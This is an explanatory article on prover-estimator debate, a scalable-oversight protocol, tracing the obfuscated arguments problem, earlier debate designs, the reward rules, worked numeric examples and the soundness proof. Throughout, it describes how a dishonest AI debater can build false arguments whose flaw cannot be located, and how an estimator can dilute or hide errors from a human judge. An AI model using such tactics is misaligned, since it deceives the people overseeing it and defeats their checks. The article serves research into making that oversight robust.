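# Prover-estimator debate and the stability of arguments

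## What problem was prover-estimator debate designed to solve?

Prover-estimator debate is a protocol for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. It responds to a failure in earlier work on AI debate, a line of research that began in 2018. In this failure, called the obfuscated arguments problem, a false argument contains an error that neither debater can find. In the new protocol, one AI system, the prover, answers a question and breaks the answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, states how probable each claim is. A human judges only a very small question at the end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules and proves two guarantees about them. Brown-Cohen submitted the first version on June 16, 2025, and a version dated July 23, 2026 corrects an error in the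 main theorem. Researchers still disagree about how much of the obfuscated arguments problem the protocol removes.

### Work that people cannot grade

Developers often train a model by having people score its outputs and rewarding those that score well. This method depends on raters being able to tell good outputs from bad ones that look good. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson. The physicist then has an incentive to be lazy and give wrong answers that look good. The report also mentions an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because that behaviour looked right in the two-dimensional clip the raters saw.

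Scalable oversight is the task of supplying accurate training feedback even when the work is too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They can't demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human judge to notice. Developers could train a system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may be mistaken, and so may the replies to them. The paper proposes continuing the objections and replies as a contest between two systems.

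### Debate, and recursive debate

In their game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, as with the strongest Go programs, and could afterwards use the opening answer without running the debate. The method depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. Their one experiment, on images of handwritten digits, was encouraging but very simple. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels,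 the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images.

A debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous. Suppose two debaters disagree about where a traveller should go on holiday, with one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments, but if both sides have played well, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

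In recursive debate, the debaters explicitly narrow their dispute. One debater supports a large claim with smaller ones, the opponent picks one it believes is false, and the first debater must defend that claim with still smaller ones. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a debater states how many primes there are below some number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent picks that half. Twenty halvings reduce a range of about a million numbers to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

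Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce the idea with a less tidy case from software. One AI system, the coder, writes a large and complex change to a program, and a second, the reviewer, checks it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function through and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, saying that the library does not behave as the coder claims. The coder points to the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. A person who has never read the change can quickly look up the version number, and that settles who gets the reward.

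To prove theorems about such games, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model that person as an oracle, which in computational complexity theory is a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. Their human-judgment oracle answers the simplest questions, at the bottom of the argument. A rule called a decomposition derives the truth of each claim from the answers to its subclaims, level by level. Its width q is the number of subclaims under each claim, and its depth d is the number of levels. The bottom level can contain up to q^d questions, and a single debate reaches one of them.

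Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, debate lets a judge limited to reasonably fast (polynomial-time) computations settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. A judge who only checks a proposed solution can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation, which real models lack. A debater with unlimited computation can count the primes in any range, so it always knows which half holds the error.

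### A flaw that neither debater can find

When a number x is the product of two different large primes, the Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that x is composite, but nobody knows a fast way to find the two primes. The security of the RSA cryptosystem relies on this difficulty. A dishonest debater can exploit it by claiming that x is prime. It splits the range of possible factors into q intervals and asserts that each one contains no factor of x. Both debaters can run the Miller-Rabin test, so both know that at least one of these assertions is false, but the opponent would have to factor x to identify which. The opponent can only guess an interval, which the dishonest debater then splits into q smaller ones, making the same assertion about each. Almost every such debate ends at a number that does not divide x, so the judge confirms the final assertion and the dishonest debater wins.

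An obfuscated argument is one known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. It undermines debate's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a debater can lie with almost no effort and the opponent cannot feasibly refute it.

If the range is restricted to numbers no greater than the square root of x, exactly one interval contains a factor, and an opponent that guesses will pick that interval with probability 1/q. It must guess right again at each level below, so it reaches the flaw with probability 1/q^d. With nine subclaims under each claim (q = 9) and four levels (d = 4), that is 1 in 6,561. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training cannot be efficient at these odds, because developers would need about q^d debates before they saw one in which the lie lost. The odds are far worse for numbers of cryptographic size. RSA-2048, a composite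 number with 2,048 binary digits, would take about 1,024 halvings, and a guesser would succeed about once in 2^1024 attempts.

Presenting the quick test does not settle the debate for the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano worked through this case in *Debate update*, the 2020 post that set out the problem. The honest debater proves, in several steps, that the test never errs when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater answers that one of those steps must be wrong, though it cannot say which. Each debater now claims that the other's argument contains an error somewhere. Checking a few steps at random does not help the judge much, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct, as is every step in the honest proof.

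Barnes and Christiano offered factoring as a simplistic illustration and did not think it would defeat a debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in a primality proof would be much easier to find than a hidden factor, so failing to find a mistake is evidence for the proof. Barnes and Christiano based their argument on debates about physics, where the honest and dishonest arguments looked far more alike.

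### The debates between people

The physics work began with OpenAI research in 2019, in which people played the debaters as stand-ins for highly capable AI systems. Barnes and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

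Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the exchange away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers responded by making the debaters recurse on a single claim, but dishonest debaters could then exploit ambiguous terms. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so a debater could leave unclear whether "the iceberg" meant the ice alone or the ice together with its air, and later choose whichever meaning helped. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so it cannot adjust its meaning to fit. This did not solve the problem of very large arguments, which the rules counted as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw.

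Barnes and Christiano focused on that weakness in 2020. They screened their judges because those recruited online had been careless. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which kept the debate questions hard for the judges. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples for three of the questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

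In their recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim holds and that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends both points in the same way. Formal logic shows why this hides the error so well. Suppose that the debater must defend a false statement F. It chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the implication is false, and if A is false, the implication is trivially true. Nobody can tell which assertion is false without settling A. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using new statements B and C. That makes four assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each has a one in four chance of being false. Every further round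 doubles the number of assertions and halves the chance that any given one is false.

Honest arguments were of little use as a comparison for these. In one example, about 30 claims covered less than half of the honest argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in the claims at the bottom to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask of a judge.

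The evidence is limited to one team, one book of physics problems and debaters who were trying to make the rules fail, and it includes no measured failure rate. A reader of the post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published arguments, and was told that the team had not tested this systematically. The work does show that people can produce such arguments in ordinary language, without cryptography, and that the best debate rules of the time could not counter them.

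Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would turn up a flaw when the argument is wrong. The argument must therefore be either fairly small or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. To supervise an AI system that makes such decisions, researchers would need to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or learn to trust how models generalise from their training data without verifying each case by debate.

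### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), by three of the designers of the new protocol, had already offered one way around the problem, but it had a drawback. The paper considers work such as legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no developer can afford to have experts read every training example in full. In its main protocol, the first debater writes out its entire chain of reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The second debater points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

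They illustrate this with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The first debater leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw, and estimates a three in four chance that a human rater would see the flaw. The second debater objects. Human raters then look at that one study, and if close to three quarters of them see the flaw, the first debater wins.

In the simplest version, where human answers never vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. If the reasoning has T steps, the honest debater needs computation on the order of T log T, and people answer a constant number of questions regardless of T. Obfuscation fails because every step is written down and the honest debater can check them all. One variant, for computations that need little memory, still works by repeated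 halving, but the honest debater can run the whole computation and so knows which half is wrong.

The drawback is the length of T. In the software example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate was meant to avoid this work. For some questions the work is impossible as well as tedious, because a model may have learned a shortcut from its training data whose full justification, in steps a person could follow, would be about as long as the training data. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented doubly-efficient debate, they acknowledged this limitation and left open whether any model of debate could give the honest debater an efficient way to win without requiring the full written argument.

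### Planting problems with known answers

In June 2024 the same group returned to recursion in a post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. They added a second oracle to their model to represent what an AI debater knows through learned heuristics. This oracle can answer every question that the human-judgment oracle can, and some others, but it may also return "I don't know". Recursion can make a debate much shorter in this setting. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI system can follow, and each unfolds into 1,000 steps that a person can follow. Writing everything out takes a million steps, while unfolding only the one step that the opponent disputes takes about 2,000 in all.

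The saving disappears when the first debater lies about what it knows. It can give definite answers, one of them wrong, where the honest response would be "I don't know". The opponent doesn't know the answers either, so it must have every step unfolded to find the wrong one.

The group proposed letting the opponent test such claims to knowledge. In the factoring case, the opponent multiplies two primes of its choice and gives the product to a fresh copy of the first debater that has not seen the debate. If the copy claims to know whether an interval contains a factor, the opponent can continue the debate on this planted problem, where it knows the true answer and can expose a lie. If the copy says it does not know, the opponent must return to the original claims. The opponent must be able to generate problems together with their solutions, a trick cryptographers call a trapdoor. The planted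 problems must also look exactly like the ones that arise in the debate, or the copy will treat them differently.

The trick does not work for some problems. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into an output that nobody can control. In a proof-of-work puzzle, the solver gets one string and must find another that makes the hash meet a fixed condition. Producing even one such puzzle together with its solution is computationally hard, so the opponent cannot plant one. The trick does work if the task is to find an input that yields a given output, because the opponent can choose the input first and compute the output from it. The group had no general account of which problems allow the trick.

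A reader of the post raised a more basic difficulty: a dishonest debater's copy could answer "I don't know" to every planted problem, leaving the opponent no better off. The group agreed that this answer would count against the debater only if the planted problem were about as hard as the original, and they did not know how to state that similarity in a useful form. They wrote that they could not make the protocol work but were preparing a different one with better properties. In prover-estimator debate, published a year later, the opponent no longer has to identify which claim is false. It assigns probabilities to the claims, and the debater who made them must show where those probabilities are wrong.

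## How does a prover-estimator debate run?

The prover answers the question, supplies the subclaims, and chooses which subclaim to debate next. The estimator only states probabilities. Brown-Cohen and co-authors call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob, so the prover is "she" and the estimator is "he".

The arrangement has been compared to code review. Someone who reads a large change to a program often can't find the bugs, but can usually tell from its structure where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests. In the debate, the prover has to supply the tests, and the estimator says how likely each one is to pass. The estimator may doubt every test and still conclude from all of them together that the code probably works.

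In the original game of Irving and colleagues, the rewards depended entirely on a person's verdict. In prover-estimator debate, a formula sets the rewards until the last round by comparing the estimator's answers at one stage with its answers at the next. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

### Questions with a proof either way

The debate starts from a yes-or-no question. The right answer must have a proof whether it is yes or no, because an honest prover may have to defend either one. A proof here is an argument that someone could check step by step, asking for a human judgment where a step needs one. For example, the question might be whether a program handles every case on a long list properly. If it does, the proof goes through all the cases, with a person's verdict on each. If it doesn't, the proof can be a single case that the program handles wrongly.

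NTIME^O(T) is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a program can check in T steps while consulting the human-judgment oracle O. coNTIME^O(T) is the counterpart for "no" answers. Brown-Cohen and co-authors work with the questions in both classes. When T grows only polynomially with the length of the question, these questions all lie in PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues reached by assuming debaters with unlimited computation.

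In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle represent other feedback from outside the model, such as a search result or a camera reading. The debaters can also consult the oracle, but they do this by predicting what a person would say, based on what they learned in training, so only the judge's questions take up a person's time.

The proof has to exist, but nobody has to write it out, so Brown-Cohen and co-authors call it implicit. The debaters access parts of it through a recursive decomposition, and the following one works for every question in the class. The top claim is that the whole record of the check is correct, and its two subclaims are that the first half is correct and that the second half is correct. Each half splits again until a claim covers one step. Each split produces two subclaims, so the width is q = 2, and a record of 1,024 steps takes ten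 splits, so the depth is d = 10. The rule for combining answers is that a claim is true if both of its subclaims are true.

Other decompositions use more subclaims and a different rule, such as a majority vote. Formally, a decomposition is a fast program that takes the original question, a claim's subclaims and the answers to those subclaims, and returns the answer to the claim. If the answers to the lowest-level subclaims are correct, the program must produce correct answers at every level above them. Both debaters know this program before the debate starts.

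A question can belong to the class even if no available model could answer all of its subclaims. In the factoring example, the claim that an interval contains no factor of x is either true or false, but neither debater can work out which. The designers wanted one set of rules to work for both easy and hard subclaims. Under these rules, an honest prover should be able to win without expanding the whole proof, and a dishonest prover should gain nothing from making an easy question hard.

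### The rules in order

The rules in the July 2026 version use a reward ratio r = 1/ρ, where ρ is the largest factor by which errors in subclaim probabilities can grow in the probability of the claim above them. If ρ is 3, r is 1/3. The rounds count down from d to 0, and the rewards in round k are proportional to r^k, so they get larger as the debate goes on.

Before the first round, the prover answers the original question yes or no. The estimator states a probability, p_d, that the correct answer is yes. A trusted source of randomness, which neither debater controls, then draws yes with probability p_d and no otherwise. If the draw matches the prover's answer, she receives an initial reward of r^(d+1). This is the smallest reward in the debate and the only one that depends directly on her answer.

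Each round from d down to 1 starts with a claim and with p_k, the probability that the estimator has already given it.

1. The prover makes a call on p_k. She says that it is too low (which counts as +1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution, that is, a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
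4. The trusted source draws one combination from that distribution, and the decomposition turns it into a result for the claim: 1 if true, 0 if false.
5. The prover receives r^k times her call times the gap between that result and p_k. The estimator receives the same amount with the opposite sign.
6. The prover picks one subclaim. It becomes the claim for the next round, and the estimator's marginal probability for it, meaning its probability taken alone, becomes p_(k−1).

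The reward in step 5 checks only whether the estimator's statements are consistent with each other, so it needs no human. Over many draws, the result averages to the probability that the estimator's joint distribution implies for the claim. If he said 0.4 earlier and his distribution now implies 0.7, the prover's average reward is r^k × 0.3 for calling "too low", −r^k × 0.3 for "too high", and zero for "about right". She makes the call before he gives the new probabilities, so she has to predict which way his estimate will move.

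A debater who has done nothing wrong can still lose reward on any single draw. In the same example, the prover loses 0.4 × r^k if the draw is 0, even though her call was right. Brown-Cohen and co-authors therefore prove guarantees about average rewards.

The joint distribution contains 2^q probabilities, or 512 for nine subclaims. This is one reason the number of subclaims under each claim has to stay small, however long the original question is. The first version of the protocol, described in the forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), had different rules at this point. The estimator gave each subclaim a probability that could depend on the answers to earlier subclaims, and the rewards rose in powers of r, a number above 2.

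The final round, k = 0, begins with a claim at the bottom of the decomposition, which concerns a small piece of the implicit proof. The prover makes her call on p_0 as before. She then has to produce that piece of the proof, and a person judges it. She receives her call times the gap between the person's verdict, 1 or 0, and p_0. Since r^0 is 1, this round has the full weight. Her payoff for the debate is the sum of the rewards from all rounds and the initial reward. (The list of rules in the paper leaves the initial reward out of that sum, but the proofs include it.)

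When the prover supplies a piece of the proof in the last round, she sees only the original question and the position of that piece. This stops her from fitting the piece to the path the debate took. For example, in a long calculation, one line might produce a number that the next line uses. A dishonest prover who could see the debate might write 17 if it ended at the first line and 19 if it ended at the second, choosing whichever number made the inspected line look right. Without that context, she gets the same request in both debates, so she gives the same number. Everything she supplies at the bottom level then belongs to one fixed proof.

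In the human debates of 2019, debaters used a similar device against ambiguous wording by cross-examining an earlier copy of their opponent. Such a copy is easy to make with a language model because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out, developers can query the same model with the earlier messages removed from its input.

### A small debate with a lying estimator

A constructed example shows how the rewards work. The question is whether a new version of a program runs faster than the old one on most of nine standard tests. It does so on six, so the right answer is yes. There is one level of decomposition (d = 1) with nine subclaims, one for each test, and a majority decides the claim. A person can settle any subclaim by comparing the two timings for that test. For this claim ρ is 3, so r is 1/3. The initial reward is 1/9, round 1 has a weight of 1/3, and the last round has a weight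 of 1.

The prover is honest and knows how every test came out. She follows the strategy from the completeness proof. She always picks the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth, and says the estimator's probability is too low if the claim is true and too high if it is false. She isn't penalized for this when the estimator is exactly right.

An honest estimator opens with an estimate of 1, the draw comes out as yes, and the prover receives 1/9, or about 0.111. The estimator's joint distribution puts all its weight on the true combination of results, so the majority holds and there is no gap in round 1. There is also no gap in the last round.

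Now suppose the estimator opens at 0.2 to deny the prover her initial reward. The draw matches her answer only one time in five, so that reward falls to an average of 0.2 × 1/9 = 0.022. In round 1 she says 0.2 is too low, and he has to give estimates for the nine tests. If he gives truthful ones, they imply that the claim is certain, which is 0.8 above his opening estimate. She receives 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.267 for that gap. Her total is 0.289, so he loses more than twice what he would have lost by being honest from the start.

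He could instead stay consistent, with a joint distribution that gives the claim a probability of 0.2. He also wants each subclaim to look nearly right. If the tests on which the new version is faster are numbered 1 to 6, he can give a probability of 0.2 to the true combination and 0.267 to each of three false ones, in which tests 1 and 2, tests 3 and 4, or tests 5 and 6 come out slower. Each false combination leaves only four tests in favour of the new version, so it no longer has a majority. The claim then has a probability of 0.2, as he said, and the prover earns nothing on average in round 1.

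But each of the six true subclaims now has a marginal probability of 0.733 when it should be 1. The prover picks any one of them and says its probability is too low. The person checks the timings and confirms the subclaim, so the prover gains 0.267. With the 0.022 from the opening, her total is again 0.289.

He can't make the error at the bottom any smaller. To overturn the majority with probability 0.8, he must get at least two of the six true subclaims wrong with that probability. His errors on the six subclaims therefore add up to at least 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so at least one is 1.6/6 = 0.267 or more.

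This also shows why the rules require a joint distribution. If he treated the tests as independent and gave each of the six a probability of 0.733, the majority would hold about 49% of the time, which is inconsistent with his opening figure. He gets down to 20% only by claiming that the failures come in pairs. The nine marginal probabilities are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to check consistency.

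The table also includes two more strategies. In one, the estimator opens at 0.2 and then moves partway back to the truth, misstating each true subclaim by 0.1. In the other, he opens honestly and lies only about the tests. The figures are all averages over the random draws.

| What the estimator does | Initial reward | Round 1 | Last round | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
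| Opens at 0.2, then tells the truth about the tests | 0.022 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Opens at 0.2 and stays consistent | 0.022 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.289 |
| Opens at 0.2, then moves part of the way back | 0.022 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.289 |
| Opens at 1, then lies about the tests | 0.111 | −0.267 | 0.267 | 0.111 |

In the last row, the prover loses money in round 1 because she called the estimator's figure of 1 too low and his new figures imply 0.2. She gets all of it back from the human judgment, so the estimator gains nothing from his late lie.

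### Why the rewards grow

The estimator's best strategy in this example is to dilute his error. He turned an error of 0.8 about the main claim into errors of 0.267 about the subclaims while staying consistent. With the same ρ, he could shrink the error to 0.089 with another level of decomposition and to about 0.03 with one more, so the estimate a person eventually checks might be almost right.

If every stage carried the same weight, the estimator could gain by opening with a false estimate and staying consistent with it. With the initial reward and both round weights in the example set to 1, an honest estimator leaves the prover a total of 1. One who opens at 0.2 and stays consistent leaves her 0.2 at the start, nothing in round 1 and 0.267 at the end, a total of 0.467. The protocol prevents this by making each round worth ρ times as much as the one before, so the penalty for an error of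 a given size rises as fast as the estimator can shrink the error.

The completeness proof does this calculation for any number of levels. Suppose that in round k the estimator's probability for the current claim is off by e, and his worst marginal probability among the subclaims is off by f. By the definition of ρ, the probability that his subclaim estimates imply for the claim is off by at most ρ × f. An honest prover therefore gains at least r^k × (e − ρf) on average in that round, which may be negative. Because r = 1/ρ, the part she can lose, r^k × ρf, equals r^(k−1) × f, which is the amount she gains in the next round for an error of f in the claim she carries forward. Each possible loss is therefore cancelled by a gain one level down. In the last round, the estimator's probability is compared with a person's verdict, which he can't adjust.

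If his opening probability was off by e, her total comes to at least

r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) × e.

With r = 1/3, d = 1 and e = 0.8, this gives 0.111 + 0.222 × 0.8 = 0.289, as in the table. The bracket is positive whenever ρ is above 1, so any error in the opening probability leaves the estimator worse off, and his best reply to an honest prover is to be honest.

Because rewards grow from round to round, the early stages of a deep debate are worth very little. With ρ = 3 and four levels, the initial reward is 1/243, and the following rounds have weights of 1/81, 1/27, 1/9, 1/3 and 1. An honest prover facing an honest estimator receives about 0.004.

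### Why the prover chooses where to look

The cancellation in the proof works only if the next round examines the subclaim with the largest error. The prover has a reason to pick that subclaim, while the estimator has a reason to avoid it. In the example, the consistent liar gave accurate probabilities for the three tests on which the new version really was slower. If he chose the subclaim, he would pick one of those three, and the person's verdict would agree with him. The prover would end up with 0.022 instead of 0.289, and lying would have spared him most of her 0.111.

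Giving the prover the choice also means that an honest estimator doesn't have to guess where the flaw is, as the opponent must in ordinary recursive debate. He can spread his doubt over all the subclaims without saying which one is false. To earn anything, the prover must then find a particular probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, which she can't do if neither debater can locate the flaw.

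In the example with the nine tests, the estimator can know how each test came out, so he can easily beat a prover who gives the wrong answer. If she answers no, he opens with a probability of 1 that the answer is yes. The draw then never matches her answer, and she loses the initial reward. His later probabilities are correct and consistent, so as long as the person's verdict is also correct, there is no gap for which she could be rewarded. Her total is 0, compared with 0.111 for the right answer. In the factoring case, the estimator has to choose his probabilities without knowing the answers.

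## How can the estimator defeat a false argument without finding its flaw?

In the factoring case, suppose the prover falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the range up to the square root of x into nine intervals and makes one claim per interval, so exactly one of the nine claims is false. She places the boundaries so that, across the numbers being debated, the factor is equally likely to lie in any interval.

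The estimator knows from the Miller-Rabin test that x is composite, so he opens with a probability of 0 that it is prime, and the prover gets no initial reward. When she presents her nine claims, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. His joint distribution gives probability 1/9 to each of the nine combinations of answers with one false claim and 0 to the other 503. x is prime only if all nine claims are true, and his distribution gives that combination probability 0. This matches his opening estimate, so the prover earns nothing in this round, whatever she calls.

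She then has to pick an interval, and the claim about it has a marginal probability of 8/9. If she calls that too low, she is right for eight numbers out of nine and gains 1/9 each time, multiplied by the weight of the round. For the ninth number she has picked the interval with the factor in it, and she loses 8/9. Her average gain is

8/9 × 1/9 − 1/9 × 8/9 = 0.

Calling it too high reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a lying prover guesses the direction of the error no better than a coin flip. In this example she can guess correctly eight times out of nine, but her one wrong guess loses as much as the eight correct guesses gain.

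If the debate has more levels, the prover splits the chosen interval into nine smaller ones. The estimator gives probability 8/9 to the combination in which none of them contains a factor, and 1/81 to each of the nine combinations in which one does. This is consistent with his previous figure, and each smaller claim now has a marginal probability of 80/81. After four levels, the marginal probability is 6,560/6,561, and a bet on the claim still wins nothing on average.

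As with the nine speed tests, the estimator stays consistent only if he states how the claims depend on each other. If he treated the first nine claims as independent, each with a probability of 8/9, the probability that all nine are true would be about 35%. A prover who expected this would say that the estimator's opening estimate of 0 was too low and gain about 0.35 times the weight of the round.

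The estimator never looks for the factor, but he must know everything about its location that the prover knows. Suppose the intervals have equal length and both prime factors of x have the same number of binary digits. The smaller prime is then more than 0.7 times the square root of x, so it always lies in one of the last three intervals. If the estimator gives the first claim a probability of 8/9, the prover can pick that claim every time, say the probability is too low, and gain 1/9 with no risk. He should instead give the first six claims a probability of 1 and divide his doubt among the other three.

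In their soundness theorem, Brown-Cohen and co-authors prove that for every strategy the prover might use, whatever she knows, there is an estimator whose probabilities she can't profitably bet against on average. They also prove an upper bound on how much larger than the prover this estimator has to be.

### Probabilities that pass every test

The proof depends on a precise definition of probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth. A test is a function that takes a question, a combination of answers to the subclaims, and the joint distribution that the estimator stated. It returns a number between −1 and 1. Imagine running a test on many questions, first with the true answers and then with answers drawn at random from the estimator's distribution. His probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, for a given set of tests and a tolerance δ, if every test f in the set satisfies

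|average of f(x, true answers, h(x)) − average of f(x, drawn answers, h(x))| < δ,

where h(x) is the distribution he states for question x.

For example, a test might return 1 if the first interval claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the boundaries make every interval equally likely, the test averages 8/9 on both the true answers and the drawn ones. If the intervals have equal length, it averages 1 on the true answers and 8/9 on the drawn ones, and the prover could earn exactly the difference, 1/9.

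The definition is a close variant of one that Dwork, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) for predictions about people, such as whether a patient will survive for five years. Each patient lives through those years only once, so it is unclear what a 70% chance of survival means for that patient or how anyone could check it. Their definition therefore judges predictions by whether any efficient test can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn using the predictions. Suppose that half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient computation can separate the two groups. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is then the best anyone can feasibly do, even though it is off by 1/2 for every patient.

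Dwork and colleagues warn that someone can learn an incorrect model of the world that no efficient inspection will expose. In a debate, this helps the estimator, whose probabilities can be far from the truth as long as the prover can't identify where they are wrong.

How large the predictor must be depends on how closely the tests can examine it. In an example from the same paper, a medical board audits a program that predicts survival. The board might see only patient files and outcomes, or also the program's prediction for each of those patients. With more access, it could run the program on any patient or read the code. If the board sees predictions only for the sampled patients, a predictor of size about s/ε² can pass, where s is the size of the tests and ε is the tolerance. If the board can run the program freely, the size of the known construction grows exponentially in 1/ε². Dwork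 and colleagues give evidence, based on standard assumptions in complexity theory, that some growth faster than any fixed polynomial is unavoidable.

The prover in a debate sees only the estimator's probabilities for the claims in front of her, so the case that needs less computation applies. The proof would no longer apply if she could ask the estimator about any other claim before placing her bets.

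### Correcting the estimates

To prove that suitable probabilities exist, Brown-Cohen and co-authors describe a procedure that would produce them.

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability. With nine subclaims, that is 1/512 each.
2. Look for a test in the set whose two averages differ by at least δ.
3. If there is one, use it to correct the estimates. When the test averages higher on the true answers, raise the probability of each combination in proportion to the test's score on it. When it averages lower, do the reverse. Then move to the nearest set of numbers that forms a valid distribution.
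4. Repeat until no test finds a difference.

In the factoring case, the estimator first gives each interval claim a probability of 1/2. The test for a single interval averages 8/9 on the true answers, about 0.39 above the estimate, so the correction raises the probability of every combination in which that claim is true. Further corrections raise the probabilities of the other claims and lower those of combinations with several false claims. With intervals of equal length, a test of the first claim would keep showing a difference until the claim's probability was close to 1.

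The procedure has to stop because it is a case of online gradient descent, a standard method for making a series of choices when an opponent sets the penalty for each choice after seeing it. Here each choice is a full set of estimates, and the penalty is the size of the gap that a test has just found. A known theorem limits how much worse the method can do, on average, than any single choice kept fixed throughout. The true answers are one such choice, and their penalty is always 0 because a test finds no gap when the estimates equal the true answers. So after T corrections the average penalty is at most 3 × √(2^q/T).

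But the procedure only makes a correction when the gap is at least δ, so the average penalty is also at least δ. T can therefore be at most 9 × 2^q/δ². With nine subclaims and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 460,800 corrections. Geometrically, each correction can bring the estimates closer to the truth by some minimum amount, and the starting distance is limited.

This limit does not depend on how hard the true answers are to compute, so factoring x could take longer than the age of the universe without adding a correction. It also doesn't depend on the number of tests. In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already extended their definition to predictions with many possible outcomes, using an algorithm that also starts from a default distribution and reweights it whenever a test succeeds. Their predictor's size grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, while the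 debate proof's grows with the square of that number. But their predictor's size also grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. In debate, that logarithm would be about as large as the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks, which is why Brown-Cohen and co-authors designed a different algorithm.

The finished estimator is in effect a list of corrections. Given a new question, he starts from equal probabilities, then goes through the list in order, running each test on every combination of answers and adjusting the probabilities before the next test. He no longer needs the true answers, because the list records which tests to run and which way to adjust.

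### From the prover's bets to a bound on her reward

The estimator has to pass only the tests that the prover could carry out, so Brown-Cohen and co-authors build the tests from the prover's strategy. The test set for each round contains every small circuit that queries that strategy at most q times. A circuit is a fixed network of simple operations, and its size is the number of operations.

The proof uses two of these tests in each round. One calculates the reward the prover receives when the decomposition turns the drawn answers into a result. The other calculates her next bet by running her strategy on the estimator's current probabilities, which gives the subclaim she picks and whether she calls its probability too high or too low. The procedure that builds the estimator can therefore check how she would exploit a draft of his probabilities and correct them before the debate. Brown-Cohen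 and Irving describe this as playing Alice, the prover, against herself. Her strategy must be fixed first, because the corrections that defeat one prover may leave errors that another could exploit.

Passing both tests limits what she can earn in a round. Suppose that the true answers to the subclaims replaced the drawn ones. Her average reward would change by less than δ, because the calculation of that reward is one of the tests. With true answers, the decomposition returns the truth about the current claim, so the reward becomes

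r^k × her call × (truth − p_k).

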